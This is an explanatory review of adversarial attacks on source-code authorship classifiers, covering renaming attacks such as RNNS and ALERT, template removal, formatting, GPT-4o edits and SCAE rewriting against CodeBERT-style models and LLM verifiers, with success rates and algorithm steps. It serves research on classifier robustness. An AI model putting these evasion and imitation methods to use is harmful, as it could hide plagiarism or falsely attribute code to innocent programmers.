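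| Attack | CodeBERT, authorship | CodeBERT, functionality | GraphCodeBERT, authorship | GraphCodeBERT, functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | 79.05% | 56.74% | 92.00% | 57.44% |
| ALERT | 35.78% | 10.04% | 61.47% | 11.22% |
| CARROT | 44.44% | 44.15% | 31.68% | 42.76% |

CODA also succeeded 97.17% of the time on authorship with CodeT5, another pretrained code model. The paper gives 78.07% for functionality, but this is probably a misprint, because the results for all three attacks on that task are identical to those for defect prediction. The printed average across tasks implies a functionality rate of about 39%.

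CODA is well suited to misleading authorship classifiers because making a program resemble the work of the second most likely author amounts to imitating that author's style. It did this with only eight training files per author, although it normally uses 64 reference programs.

Which task is more vulnerable depends on the attack, however. CARROT did about equally well on both tasks against CodeBERT, and it did better on functionality than on authorship against GraphCodeBERT.

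#### RNNS

*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced RNNS, an attack that only renames variables. It tries 16 short names for each variable, then starts the attack with the variable whose name most affects the model's probabilities. The replacement names come from real code, and a separate network represents each one as a vector.

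For each variable, RNNS tries the 60 permitted names closest to a search point and keeps any name that brings the confidence in the true label to a new low. It then moves the search point in the direction of the changes that have worked. If *E*(·) is the vector for a name, the new search point is

*E*(current name) + *d*

where *d* is a running average of past changes. At each update, the new *d* is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times *E*(current name) − *E*(previous name). If going from `sum` to `total` lowered the model's confidence, RNNS next looks near `total`, slightly further in the same direction. New names must be similar to the original name and of similar length.

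For functionality, Zhang, Ma and colleagues used three sets of programs from CodeNet.

| Dataset | Label | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCJ (Python) | Author | 73.39% | 80.39% | 71.79% |
| Java250 | Problem | 75.12% | 72.30% | 63.80% |
| Python800 | Problem | 77.88% | 71.42% | 69.07% |
| C1000 | Problem | 72.96% | 72.23% | 59.00% |

Authorship was the easiest target with GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, but only the third easiest with CodeBERT. Most of the differences are small, and the authorship figures are imprecise because the test set has only 132 files. CodeBERT classified 109 of them correctly, and RNNS misled it on 80 of those. The margin of error on that success rate is about 8 percentage points either way, so CodeBERT's results do not show that one task was easier to attack than another.

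RNNS did much worse when it had to make the classifier attribute code to a particular author. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 6.4% against CodeBERT with 66 authors. If edits could turn any author's solution into any other's, imitation would always work against a classifier that correctly attributed the imitated author's own solution. Renaming alone falls far short of that because it leaves the loops, statements and algorithm unchanged.

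#### Why the success rates do not rank the tasks

Whether authorship looks more vulnerable than functionality can depend on the functionality dataset. Both studies ran ALERT against CodeBERT and got nearly the same success rate for authorship, 35.78% and 34.98%. For functionality, the success rate was 10.04% in the first study, which used OJ, but between 50.50% and 58.30% in the second, which used three CodeNet sets.

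The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to the argument about style. In the CODA study, the models had about 400 training programs for each functionality label but only eight for each author. The datasets vary in number of labels, programming language and program length. The variable names that RNNS replaced averaged nearly four characters in the authorship set, but fewer than two in Python800 and C1000.

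One result from RNNS fits the idea that authorship classification depends heavily on style. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed the limits on new names, the attack's success rate rose by 11 to 18 percentage points on authorship, to between 88.88% and 91.74%, and by 2 to 12 points on the functionality sets. A wider choice of names may help more when the names are evidence of who wrote the code. But the authorship set's small size and longer names could also explain some of the difference.

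A fairer comparison would use the same files for both tasks. Researchers could use the set of 204 authors to train one type of model twice, once to identify the problem a program solves and once to identify its author, with the same number of examples per label. They could then attack both versions with the same edits. Neither study did this. The experiment would show which classifier is easier to mislead, but even if the attacks succeeded equally often, the authorship classifier might have less room to improve. A better functionality classifier could get every misclassified program right, whereas some programs that fooled the authorship classifier might no longer contain enough evidence to identify their authors.

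## Which cues do authorship classifiers rely on?

An authorship classifier can use anything that differs between programmers, from indent width to the choice of algorithm. The 23 style attributes in the catalogue by Li and colleagues cover much of this range. The table groups these cues roughly by how easy they are to change, starting with layout, which the catalogue leaves out.

| Kind of cue | Attributes in the catalogue | Example | What an edit involves |
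|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | None | Tabs or spaces | Running a formatting tool |
| Names | Naming convention; names of temporary variables; other local names | `myCount` or `my_count` | Renaming every occurrence |
| Templates and headers | Included headers; macros; the programmer's own types; global constants; namespaces | A file that starts with `using namespace std;` | Adding or deleting lines near the top, and sometimes adjusting the code below |
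| Library calls | Input and output functions; memory allocation; redirecting input to a file; synchronising C and C++ streams | `cout` or `printf` | Swapping the call and converting its arguments |
| Syntax | Where variables are declared; where they get their first value; one declaration or several; assignments; increments; array access; `return 0`; loops; conditionals; combined `if` conditions | `i++` or `i += 1` | Applying a separate rewriting rule to each construct |
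| Program structure | Depth of nesting or length of functions | Three loops inside one another | Splitting functions or redesigning the program |

Li and colleagues sort the attributes differently, into five lexical, seven syntactic and eleven semantic ones. They count the choice of loop as semantic because it concerns control flow, even though swapping one loop for another doesn't change what the program does.

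Sixteen of the attributes have only a few possible values. If each had just two and programmers chose them independently, there would still be 2^16 = 65,536 combinations, far more than the 204 authors in the usual contest set. Real choices distinguish authors less well than this, because most programmers favor the same options and many are inconsistent.

Software can change the measured value of an attribute without reproducing the habit behind it. In one example from the catalogue's developers, the original program has three levels of nesting and the victim's programs average two. Their tool moves part of `main` into a new function called `split_main`, which reduces the nesting to two levels, though the victim presumably has a better way of dividing up a program.

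The catalogue lists only what an imitator could exploit, so it leaves out unusual choices that would make a program needlessly complicated. It doesn't show which cues a classifier depends on. To find that out, researchers have to remove a cue and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Templates that nobody runs

Removing a cue from the test files alone shows how heavily the trained classifier depends on it. If researchers also remove the cue from the training files and retrain the classifier, they can see how well the remaining cues replace it. The test-only result is a better guide to what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can usually edit only the file under examination.

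Arp and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, did both with the set of 204 contest authors. When they compared each programmer's files with one another, they found that most contestants had copied code from one problem to the next. Contestants are in a hurry, so they paste a personal template into every file in case they need it. With a template, the program that adds the numbers from 1 to n might look like this:

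```cpp
#include <stdio.h>
typedef long long ll;
const int MOD = 1000000007;

ll power(ll b, ll e) {
    ll r = 1;
    while (e > 0) {
        if (e % 2) r = r * b % MOD;
        b = b * b % MOD;
        e /= 2;
    }
    return r;
}

int main() {
    int n, sum = 0;
    scanf("%d", &n);
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
        sum += i;
    printf("%d\n", sum);
    return 0;
}
```

Eleven of the 20 lines of code here do nothing. But if Alice pastes them into all eight of her files, a classifier can identify her by matching the copies, without learning how she solves problems.

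Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes unused code and tested it on DL-CAIS and the random forest that Quiring and colleagues had attacked. When they cleaned only the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. When they also cleaned the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% below its original level for DL-CAIS and 7% below for the random forest.

So the classifiers had been relying on the templates even though other parts of the files contained nearly as good evidence. Deleting unused code preserves behaviour, so an attacker could mislead either classifier roughly half the time by running a clean-up tool, without any queries or search. SHIELD exploits the same weakness by inserting code that never runs.

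The small loss after retraining is encouraging, and Arp and colleagues conclude that the retrained classifiers identify authors more reliably. But they did not attack the retrained classifiers, and the remaining cues include variable names, loops and library calls, which an attacker can still edit.

### Formatting and minification

*Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* (Balla, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli, 2024) tested two tools that programmers use for ordinary reasons. Black reformats Python code to a single standard, changing indentation, blank lines, quotation marks and some brackets. Python Minifier shrinks files by removing spaces and comments and shortening names.

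Their data came from 59 Google Code Jam contestants with ten files each: six for training, two for tuning and two for testing. The classifier was similar to PbNN but took its paths from a concrete syntax tree, which keeps the punctuation that an AST drops. They trained a version on ASTs for comparison. They retrained the classifier for each version of the data and always ignored comments.

| Version of the code | Tree | Accuracy |
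|---|---|---|
| Original | Concrete | 67.86% |
| Formatted with Black | Concrete | 52.68% |
| Minified | Concrete | 50.00% |
| Original | Abstract | 51.00% |

Guessing would be right 1.69% of the time, so both tools leave plenty of evidence of authorship. Formatting lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, to about what the classifier achieved on ASTs, which contain no formatting. Balla and colleagues conclude that both tools cancel the benefit of concrete syntax but don't affect deeper aspects of style.

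Minification did surprisingly little extra damage, given that it also replaces names. The gap of 2.68 points is about three of the 118 test files, which is too few to show whether minification hides authors better than formatting does. The experiment also doesn't show that names are unimportant, because the classifier was retrained on minified code and could learn to identify authors without the original names. The short names would be new to a classifier trained on ordinary code.

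Layout may also matter less to a stronger classifier. Bogomolov and colleagues built a random forest that uses tokens and AST paths but no layout, and it reached 95.9% on the full set of 70 Python authors from which the 59 came. Their neural network, PbNN, reached only 72.3% on the same data because it had too few training examples. The version by Balla and colleagues had even fewer training examples, and it used at most 200 paths from each file, out of an average of about 7,000. A model with so little evidence probably benefits more from any additional cue.

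### Why contest code is easy to attribute

Google Code Jam is still the most common source of data. Horváth and colleagues found that 25 of the 47 studies in their 2026 survey used it, while 15 used code from GitHub. They also found that researchers rarely tested a model on a different kind of data from the kind it was trained on, and paid little attention to how models behave under attack.

Contest data became popular partly because everyone solves the same problems, so the task doesn't reveal who wrote the code. But the files are also unusually consistent, since each one reads input, computes an answer and prints it. An author's habits therefore have little reason to vary between training and testing. The files in a set also often come from a single contest, which leaves little time for those habits to change.

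Every contest file also has one known author. In a shared repository, several people may have worked on the same function, and the usual tool for assigning credit, `git blame`, attributes each line to the last person who changed it. These labels are sometimes wrong, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference in accuracy. When Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues deliberately swapped authors between contest files in *Git Blame Who?* (2017), accuracy fell by about the same percentage as the share of labels they had corrupted, as long as that share was fairly small.

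### Code from repositories

Dauber and colleagues collected C++ code by 106 programmers on GitHub and used `git blame` to split it into fragments that each had a single author. The fragments averaged 4.9 lines, and in a subset they examined closely, more than half were one line long. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' method had been about 93% accurate with 1,600 contest authors. Dauber and colleagues used a random forest with features based on that method's, and it identified the author of a single fragment about 73% of the time.

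Accuracy rose sharply when they knew that several fragments came from the same account. They classified each fragment separately and averaged the scores. If *h*(*x*) is the list of scores for fragment *x*, the combined scores for *n* fragments are

(*h*(*x*₁) + *h*(*x*₂) + … + *h*(*x*ₙ)) / *n*

Suppose Alice wrote two fragments. The classifier scores the first 0.30 for Alice, 0.40 for Bob and 0.10 for Carol, and the second 0.35, 0.05 and 0.40. It gets both wrong, but Alice has the highest average, 0.325, because the classifier picks a different wrong author each time. Accuracy was 95% with pairs of fragments and 99% with groups of 15.

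Ordinary repository code can contain a lot of evidence about who wrote it, but some of that evidence may be about the project rather than the author. Dauber and colleagues did not keep the training and testing projects separate, and they acknowledge that code specific to one function of the software could have inflated the results for groups.

Bogomolov and colleagues measured this effect directly. They use "work context" to mean everything around a programmer that affects the code, including neighbouring files, the project's subject, and the team's naming rules and tools. Their model reached 98% accuracy on 40 Java projects with one author each, where recognising the project is enough to identify the author.

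For a harder test, they took newly written methods (Java's term for functions) from IntelliJ IDEA, a large programming tool with hundreds of contributors. They split each developer's methods between training and testing in nine ways, using the same methods each time. In the most lenient split, methods from neighbouring folders deep in the project could be separated, with one used for training and the other for testing. In the strictest, a developer's training and test methods came from different top-level folders.

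| Model | Most lenient split | Strictest split |
|---|---|---|
| PbNN | 48% | 22% |
| Random forest | 42.2% | 19.6% |

More than half of the accuracy in the lenient split thus depended on training and test code coming from nearby parts of the project. Even the lenient result is far below 98%, partly because a method contains less evidence of authorship than a file and everyone in the project follows the same conventions.

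Repository code isn't always harder to attribute than contest code. Balla and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Tereszkowski-Kaminski and others in which accuracy was 95% for 100 contest authors and 60% for 100 GitHub authors. But when Li and colleagues tested PbNN on Java, it was more accurate on single-author GitHub projects (95.4%) than on contest code (86.2%), while DL-CAIS was less accurate on GitHub (88.4%) than on contest code (98.5%). The datasets also had different numbers of authors and files, so a GitHub accuracy figure means little unless we know how the researchers collected and split the files.

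### Code from classrooms

Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, trained CodeBERT on contest solutions and on coursework from a technical university. They always tested it on tasks for which the training data contained no solution by the same author.

| Data | Authors | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, several rounds | 10 | 92.6% | 10% |
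| Contest, several rounds | 1,000 | 70.7% | 0.1% |
| Coursework with one expected solution | 690 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Open-ended coursework | 812 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

On coursework, the classifier did no better than guessing. The contest data had an advantage, since the researchers chose the most active contestants, while the students averaged fewer than four submissions each. But a shortage of files doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. Dauber and colleagues reached 54% with only four samples, each at least 38 lines long, from each of 90 GitHub programmers. They used a random forest, which usually works better than a neural network when examples are scarce, so the choice of model may explain some of the difference.

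Yemets and Horváth suggest several other reasons for the gap between contest and coursework data. Beginners' habits are still changing, and their assignments are short. Templates help distinguish contestants, who each have their own, but an instructor's starter code appears in every student's file and makes the students look alike. The poor result on open-ended projects suggests that narrow assignments do not fully explain the gap. Other types of model showed a similar gap in a companion benchmark.

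### Spurious, editable and hard-to-edit cues

These experiments point to three reasons why a cue may fail.

| Cue | Example | Why it can identify the author | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An unused template in every file | The author pasted the same text into the training and test files | Deleting or copying the text, or moving to a setting where the author doesn't paste it |
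| Real but editable | A preference for for loops | The author tends to make the same choice in new code | An edit that changes the choice |
| Hard to edit | The way an author breaks a problem into steps | The author tends to approach problems in a similar way | A different kind of task, a project's rules or a change in the author's habits |

Spurious cues help explain why accuracy can fall so far when the data changes, and why adding or deleting idle code has such a large effect. They resemble the name `sushu` in functionality classification, which predicts the label without determining it. A template does come from its author, so calling it spurious is a judgement about what the classifier should learn. It would be reasonable evidence in a dispute about contest entries, but weak evidence of who wrote a company's payroll software. The retraining experiment by Arp and colleagues showed that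 better data can remove much of this weakness.

Cleaning the data does not stop an attacker from editing the coding habits a classifier relies on. A preference for `for` loops is evidence of authorship until an attacker rewrites the loops, but a classifier that ignores loops loses that evidence. The classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained to ignore such differences were less accurate on unedited contest code than ordinary classifiers.

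The successful attacks rarely change habits that are hard to edit, so these habits explain few of the successes. It is unclear how well a classifier could do with only these habits, because none of the experiments above removed templates, layout, names and every editable construct at the same time, retrained the classifier and then tested it on a new project.

Such habits could also be unreliable without an attacker. Bogomolov and colleagues sorted each IntelliJ developer's methods by date and divided them into ten periods, mostly of 4 to 12 months. Models trained on one period became less accurate on later ones, and over the longest gaps accuracy fell to less than a third of its earlier level. Part of the decline may reflect changes in the project rather than in developers' habits, but both kinds of change would affect a classifier trained on someone's old code.

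## Are pretrained language models harder to mislead about authorship?

A pretrained code model processes a lot of code before it learns to recognise particular authors, so it might pick up on habits that are hard to disguise. In tests with one edit at a time, most of these models were harder to mislead than an older network. But an attack with access to their scores misled five of them most of the time by renaming variables alone.

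The broadest comparison is a 2025 study, since revised, by Dipongkor and colleagues. They trained seven pretrained models on six datasets containing about 12,000 programs by 463 developers in total. Four of the models have 125 million parameters each: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and a ContraBERT version of each, which had extra training to make it more robust. The others are UniXcoder (223 million), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). The older baseline was PbNN, the path-based network.

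### Short and similar programs

On five datasets of contest and GitHub code, the pretrained models averaged 96% accuracy, while PbNN ranged from 71% to 97%. The sixth dataset was much harder, with the pretrained models averaging 67% and PbNN getting 32%. It holds 4,753 solutions by 198 authors from LeetCode, a website for practising programming problems in various languages.

One reason is that many LeetCode solutions are very short. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model, was right about 50% of the programs with at most 50 tokens, 76% of those with 201 to 500 tokens, and all of those with more than 2,000. The solutions also resemble one another. Some of the most often misattributed programs were C++ solutions to "Power of Two", which asks whether a number n is a power of two. Most people choose a method that takes the same time for any n, and it can fit on one line:

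```cpp
return n > 0 && (n & (n - 1)) == 0;
```

In binary, a power of two contains a single 1, and the `&` operation removes the lowest 1, leaving zero. LeetCode supplies the function's name and parameter, so a programmer who knows this trick has almost no choices to make. Yemets and Horváth tested CodeBERT on coursework, where it did no better than guessing, and that coursework may be a more extreme case of the same problem.

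Accuracy also varied by language. The pretrained models averaged 64% on C++ and 94% on C#, although 62% of the programs were in C++ and only 2% in C#. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on C++ to many people solving the same problem in much the same way. But the C++ programs came from 142 authors and the C# programs from only four, so a model that recognises C# can narrow the candidates to those four.

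### One edit at a time

For the robustness test, the researchers took 4,072 LeetCode programs that at least one pretrained model had attributed correctly. They gave each program to OpenAI's GPT-4o with 28 different prompts, each for one kind of edit, such as changing the naming style, turning for loops into while loops, moving statements into a new function or removing comments.

This produced 114,016 variants, of which 47,716 (42%) passed LeetCode's tests. The researchers then used a parser to check that the requested edit was possible and that GPT-4o had made it and no other kind of change, which left 35,498. Some of the failures were avoidable. For example, one prompt gives `!(a > b)` as a replacement for `a < b`, which is wrong when the two numbers are equal.

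| Model | Clean accuracy on LeetCode | Attack success rate | Implied accuracy after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbNN | 32% | 42.18% | 19% |
| Code Llama | 69% | 56.57% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 74% | 28.74% | 53% |
| UniXcoder | 68% | 25.42% | 51% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 66% | 17.92% | 54% |
| CodeBERT | 60% | 17.83% | 49% |
| ContraBERT, from GraphCodeBERT | 66% | 16.64% | 55% |
| ContraBERT, from CodeBERT | 66% | 15.72% | 56% |

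The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of variants that failed to mislead the model. It is only a rough estimate of accuracy on edited programs, because some programs had more valid variants than others. DeepSeek-Coder was easier to mislead than CodeBERT, but it would probably still get slightly more of the edited programs right. Apart from Code Llama, all the pretrained models are within a few points of one another and far above PbNN.

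The success rate is measured per variant, but an attacker needs only one variant that works. Each program had about nine valid variants on average. If each variant had an independent 18% chance of misleading CodeBERT, at least one would succeed for 1 − 0.82⁹ ≈ 83% of programs. The chances are not independent, since some programs are easier to disguise than others, so the true figure would be lower, though probably still well above 18%.

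The researchers also never combined edits, whereas the tree search by Quiring and colleagues does. The edits that worked best tended to change the most lines: rewriting loops, reorganising functions, removing comments or unused code, and adding print statements. An attacker who combined several would change more of the program and might well succeed more often.

### Renaming with the model's scores

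The same study also used ALERT, the renaming attack from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*. ALERT looks for names that fit the surrounding code and uses the classifier's confidence to decide which variables to rename.

1. **Propose names.** ALERT hides a variable's name and asks a pretrained model such as CodeBERT to fill the gap. From 60 candidates for each occurrence, it keeps the 30 whose vectors are most similar to the original name's.
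2. **Rank the variables.** It replaces one occurrence of a variable at a time with an "unknown" marker and records how far the classifier's confidence in the true author falls. The variable's importance is the sum of these falls.
3. **Replace names greedily.** Starting with the most important variable, it tries every candidate name. If none changes the predicted author, it keeps the name that lowers confidence the most and moves on to the next variable.
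4. **Search combinations.** If the greedy search fails, a genetic algorithm takes over. It mixes sets of renamings, makes random changes to them and keeps the sets that lower confidence the most.

In the program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, suppose that hiding the three occurrences of `sum` one at a time lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, while hiding any one of the four occurrences of `i` lowers it by 0.01. These drops add up to an importance of 0.17 for `sum` and 0.04 for `i`, so ALERT renames `sum` first.

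The original 2022 experiment used the contest set of 660 Python files. On unedited code, CodeBERT's accuracy was 90.35% and GraphCodeBERT's was 89.48%. The table compares three ways of searching the same pool of natural names.

| Search method | Success against CodeBERT | Success against GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| MHM's random search | 19.27% | 32.11% |
| ALERT, greedy search only | 30.28% | 46.79% |
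| ALERT, full version | 35.78% | 61.47% |

A better search therefore nearly doubled the success rate without any new kind of edit. ALERT also made about half as many queries as the random search, averaged over authorship and two other tasks. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate on unedited code, but the full attack misled GraphCodeBERT far more often.

Dipongkor and colleagues ran ALERT on their five smaller pretrained models. ALERT succeeded in 67% to 80% of cases, while GPT-4o's renaming succeeded in 18% to 25%. They attribute ALERT's higher success rate to its access to the pretrained model from which the classifier was built, and argue that a real attacker would rarely have such access.

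That argument is only partly convincing. CodeBERT is public, so anyone can use it to propose names. ALERT needs the classifier only for its confidence in the true author, and the tree search needs similar information. The GPT-4o renaming prompts only changed the style of existing names, for example from `plus_one` to `plusOne`, and each program got one attempt per prompt, while ALERT chose new names and could keep trying. The gap therefore reflects ALERT's wider choice of names and repeated attempts as well as its use of scores.

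Success rates differ again for other attacks on pretrained authorship classifiers. *A Small Leak Sinks All* (2025), a study of weaknesses that carry over between code models, reports that its own attack succeeded 22.55% to 29.67% of the time on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. An earlier attack, CodeTAE, succeeded 5.88% to 15.38% of the time on the same models. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) introduced GraphCodeAttack, which uses structural code patterns instead of renaming. The review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports that GraphCodeAttack's success rate against CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT averaged 84.1% over authorship and two other tasks. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* found that attacks that made more queries generally succeeded more often.

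The GPT-4o test supports the claim that six of the seven models are more robust than PbNN, on LeetCode programs, to edits chosen without seeing the classifier's output. Such edits include a colleague's tidying up, or a disguise by an author who cannot query the classifier. The evidence doesn't support the claim that the models are also more robust to an attacker who queries them and adapts. ALERT succeeded at least two thirds of the time against all five models that Dipongkor and colleagues attacked with it. PbNN was not among those five, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pretraining helps against this kind of attacker.

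### Why might some models resist edits better?

Dipongkor and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences between models, and each has problems.

#### Accuracy and size

They observe that more accurate models tend to be easier to mislead, and that smaller models are more robust. To make the comparison fairer, they repeated the attack using only programs that all the models had attributed correctly. On these programs, success rates were 10.96% to 13.40% for the four small models, 16.05% for UniXcoder and 19.20% for DeepSeek-Coder.

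This pattern depends on very few models. CodeBERT was the least accurate of the pretrained models, yet it was easier to mislead than the other three small ones. PbNN was far less accurate than any of them and easier to mislead than all but Code Llama. The main evidence is therefore UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder, which differ from the small models in architecture and pretraining as well as in size and accuracy.

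Code Llama's result is even harder to interpret because the researchers lacked the memory to train the whole model. They instead used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.24% of the model. Code Llama was still about as accurate as UniXcoder, so partial training didn't prevent it from learning the task, but it may have made the model rely on cues that are easy to disturb. Only a fully trained version could show how much of the 56.57% success rate is due to the model itself.

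#### Relying on many kinds of token

Another explanation is that the models use different parts of the code. The researchers applied Integrated Gradients, a method that gives each token a share of the credit for a prediction, and sorted the tokens into 14 categories. For the four small models, the credit was spread fairly evenly across the categories. For the others, it was concentrated on keywords (Code Llama), identifiers and special tokens (UniXcoder), or comments and preprocessor lines such as `#include` (PbNN). Each edit leaves at least one category unchanged, so a model that uses many categories should still have some evidence for its prediction.

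The idea is plausible, but the edits often leave little untouched. In the researchers' list, half of the 28 edits affect at least 11 of the 14 categories. The ALERT results are an even bigger problem for this explanation. ALERT changes only variable names, so a model that spreads its reliance evenly should still have plenty of other evidence. Yet in the same study, ALERT misled the four small models at least 67% of the time. Perhaps these models rely on names more than the average scores suggest, or a model can spread its reliance widely and still be close to changing its answer.

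The comparison also shows only a correlation. The four models with the most even spread are the same size and have nearly the same architecture, so the spread, the size or the architecture could explain their results. A better test would train two versions of one model, one that relies on many categories and one that relies on few.

#### Contrastive pretraining

The two ContraBERT models come from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ContraBERT*. They continued the training of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT using functions and altered copies of them. The alterations include renaming variables, renaming the function, swapping two independent lines and inserting code with no effect. The model learns to give a function and its altered copy similar vectors, and to give other functions different ones. Let *q* be the vector for the original function, *k*₊ the vector for its altered copy and *k*ᵢ the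 vectors for other functions. Training tries to reduce

−log( exp(*q* · *k*₊ / *t*) / (exp(*q* · *k*₊ / *t*) + Σ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / *t*)) )

where the dot measures similarity and *t* is a constant that controls how much small differences count. Suppose *t* is 0.1, the altered copy has a similarity of 0.9 to the original and there is one other function, with a similarity of 0.8. The loss is then about 0.31. If training lowers the other function's similarity to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.02. This is called contrastive training.

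Liu, Wu and colleagues tested robustness on clone detection, using OJ programs. When they randomly renamed up to eight variables, CodeBERT remained correct on only about 40% of the programs it had originally handled correctly, compared with 65% for ContraBERT, a version of CodeBERT with extra training. ContraBERT's figure fell to 29% when they left variable renaming out of that training, so its protection came largely from training on the same edit that the test used.

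Ignoring names makes sense when classifying what a program does, but names are part of the evidence of who wrote it. Liu, Wu and colleagues did not test authorship, but the later study did. Both ContraBERT models were somewhat harder to mislead than the models they were built from, by 2.1 percentage points for CodeBERT and 1.3 for GraphCodeBERT. The gains were larger for renaming and reordering, the edits used in their training.

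This did not consistently reduce accuracy on unedited code. The ContraBERT version of CodeBERT did better than the original on LeetCode (66% against 60%) but worse on the C++ contest set (94% against 98%), which has only 160 files. A likely reason is that training on author labels let the model use names again, which would also help explain why ALERT could still mislead it.

Even the small gains may come from the ContraBERT models' extra training rather than the contrastive step. Liu, Wu and colleagues checked for this in clone detection by training CodeBERT on the same extra data without the contrastive step. CodeBERT's score rose from 84.29 to 86.34, while ContraBERT scored 90.46. The authorship study did not include this control.

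Contrastive training can also use author labels. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained UniXcoder to give similar vectors to changes by the same Linux developer, rather than to altered copies of the same code. On developers it had not seen in training, it would rate a pair of changes by the same author as more similar than a pair by different authors about 93% of the time. However, much of this performance came from the written messages that accompany the changes, and the test did not measure resistance to style edits.

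#### The choice of programs and baseline

The gap in robustness between PbNN and the pretrained models may also depend on the data. The GPT-4o test used only LeetCode, where PbNN was right about a third of the time. A classifier with low accuracy on unedited programs may have low confidence even in its correct answers, so a small edit could change them. On the GitHub Java set, where PbNN reached 97%, the gap might be much smaller. PbNN was also the only older method in the comparison, so the result doesn't show that pretrained models are more robust than earlier classifiers in general.

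The selection of programs may also matter. The test included only programs that a pretrained model had attributed correctly and that GPT-4o could edit without breaking. These requirements may have excluded long or complicated programs more often than others.

### General-purpose models without extra training

Large general-purpose models can compare programs without training on the authors involved. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* tested eight of them on authorship verification, using 100 pairs of C++ contest programs by the same author and 100 by different authors. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, did best, with accuracy of up to about 89%. Some of the others were of no use, including a Llama model that labeled almost every pair "same author".

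The two best models could also pick an author from a long list. Since hundreds of programs would not fit into one prompt, the researchers ran a tournament. They compared the unknown program with one sample from each of up to 12 candidates, sent the most similar candidate to the next round and repeated this until one was left. With 500 C++ authors from GitHub, GPT-4o named the right one 66% of the time and Gemini 65%, at a cost of about $1.60 per program. With 686 Java authors, GPT-4o was right 68.7% of the time and Gemini 50%. These results are impressive for a single sample per author, but the code came from repositories with one contributor each, so a model may sometimes have recognised the project rather than the programmer.

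The researchers then tested verification on programs altered by the tree search and by Li and colleagues' method. To test hiding, they paired an author's original program with a disguised program by the same author. To test imitation, they paired an author's program with someone else's program edited to look like that author's work. The table shows how often, out of 100 pairs, each model answered "same author". The long prompt listed many features to consider.

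| Model and prompt | Same author, unaltered | Same author, disguised by tree search | Same author, disguised by Li's method | Different authors, unaltered | Imitation by tree search | Imitation by Li's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 84 | 32 | 31 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, long prompt | 94 | 56 | 44 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Gemini, short prompt | 67 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
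| Gemini, long prompt | 89 | 32 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

Hiding a program's authorship worked well. With the short prompt, GPT-4o recognised 84 of the 100 unaltered same-author pairs but only 32 of those disguised by the tree search. Imitating another author made little difference. In most cases, the models were not much more likely to mistake the edited programs for the victim's work than to confuse any two authors.

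*I Can Find You in Seconds!* describes the models as fairly robust, based on an overall accuracy of up to 65.5% on altered code. That figure averages the hiding and imitation tests, so the models' good results against imitation offset much of their poor results against hiding. A model that answered "different authors" every time would score 50%. Warning GPT-4o that some programs might be altered raised its best accuracy to 70%. With the short prompt, the warning increased the number of pairs disguised by the tree search that it recognised from 32 to 46, but also increased the number of imitations it accepted from 12 to 16.

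Neither attack was designed to mislead GPT-4o or Gemini, and neither used feedback from them. An attacker who repeatedly queried the language model and adjusted the code might imitate an author more successfully. The 2017 contest programs may also have been in the models' training data, which could have made the unaltered pairs easier to recognise. The GitHub programs were recent enough to reduce that risk, but altered versions of them were not tested.

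## What happens when a language model writes or rewrites the code?

The attacks described so far leave much of a program as its author wrote it, but a language model can rewrite the whole program or write it from scratch. Investigators may then want to know who wrote the original, which model produced the code, or whether a person or a model wrote it. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions may be useless for another. For example, if Alice asks a model to rewrite the program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, the result may contain plenty of evidence of the model's involvement but little of Alice's.

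### Who wrote a program before a model rewrote it?

*Untargeted Code Authorship Evasion with Seq2Seq Transformation* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2023) presents SCAE, a tool that rewrites whole C++ programs. It is based on StructCoder, a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes one string of tokens and produces another. StructCoder originally translated between programming languages, such as from Java to C#. Choi and colleagues trained it to turn C++ into C++ in a different style, using pairs of programs that Quiring and colleagues' tree search had produced from the same original. Once trained, SCAE can rewrite a program without querying a classifier.

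SCAE rewrote 320 programs from the set of 204 contest authors. Of the rewrites, 272 (85%) compiled and behaved like the originals, 40 had syntax errors and 8 gave different output. DL-CAIS named the wrong author 95.77% of the time and the random forest 88.74%. It is unclear whether these rates include the broken programs. Either way, at least about 81% of the 320 rewrites worked and were misattributed by DL-CAIS, and at least about 74% worked and were misattributed by the random forest. The classifiers would have misattributed some of these programs without any rewriting, since DL-CAIS was only 84.98% accurate on unaltered code.

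The tree search misled both classifiers slightly more often than SCAE did, 99% of the time, but took about eight days to process 320 programs. SCAE took two and a half days to train and then 58 minutes to rewrite them. Because SCAE learned from the tree search's output, its success mainly shows that a model can learn edits already known to work.

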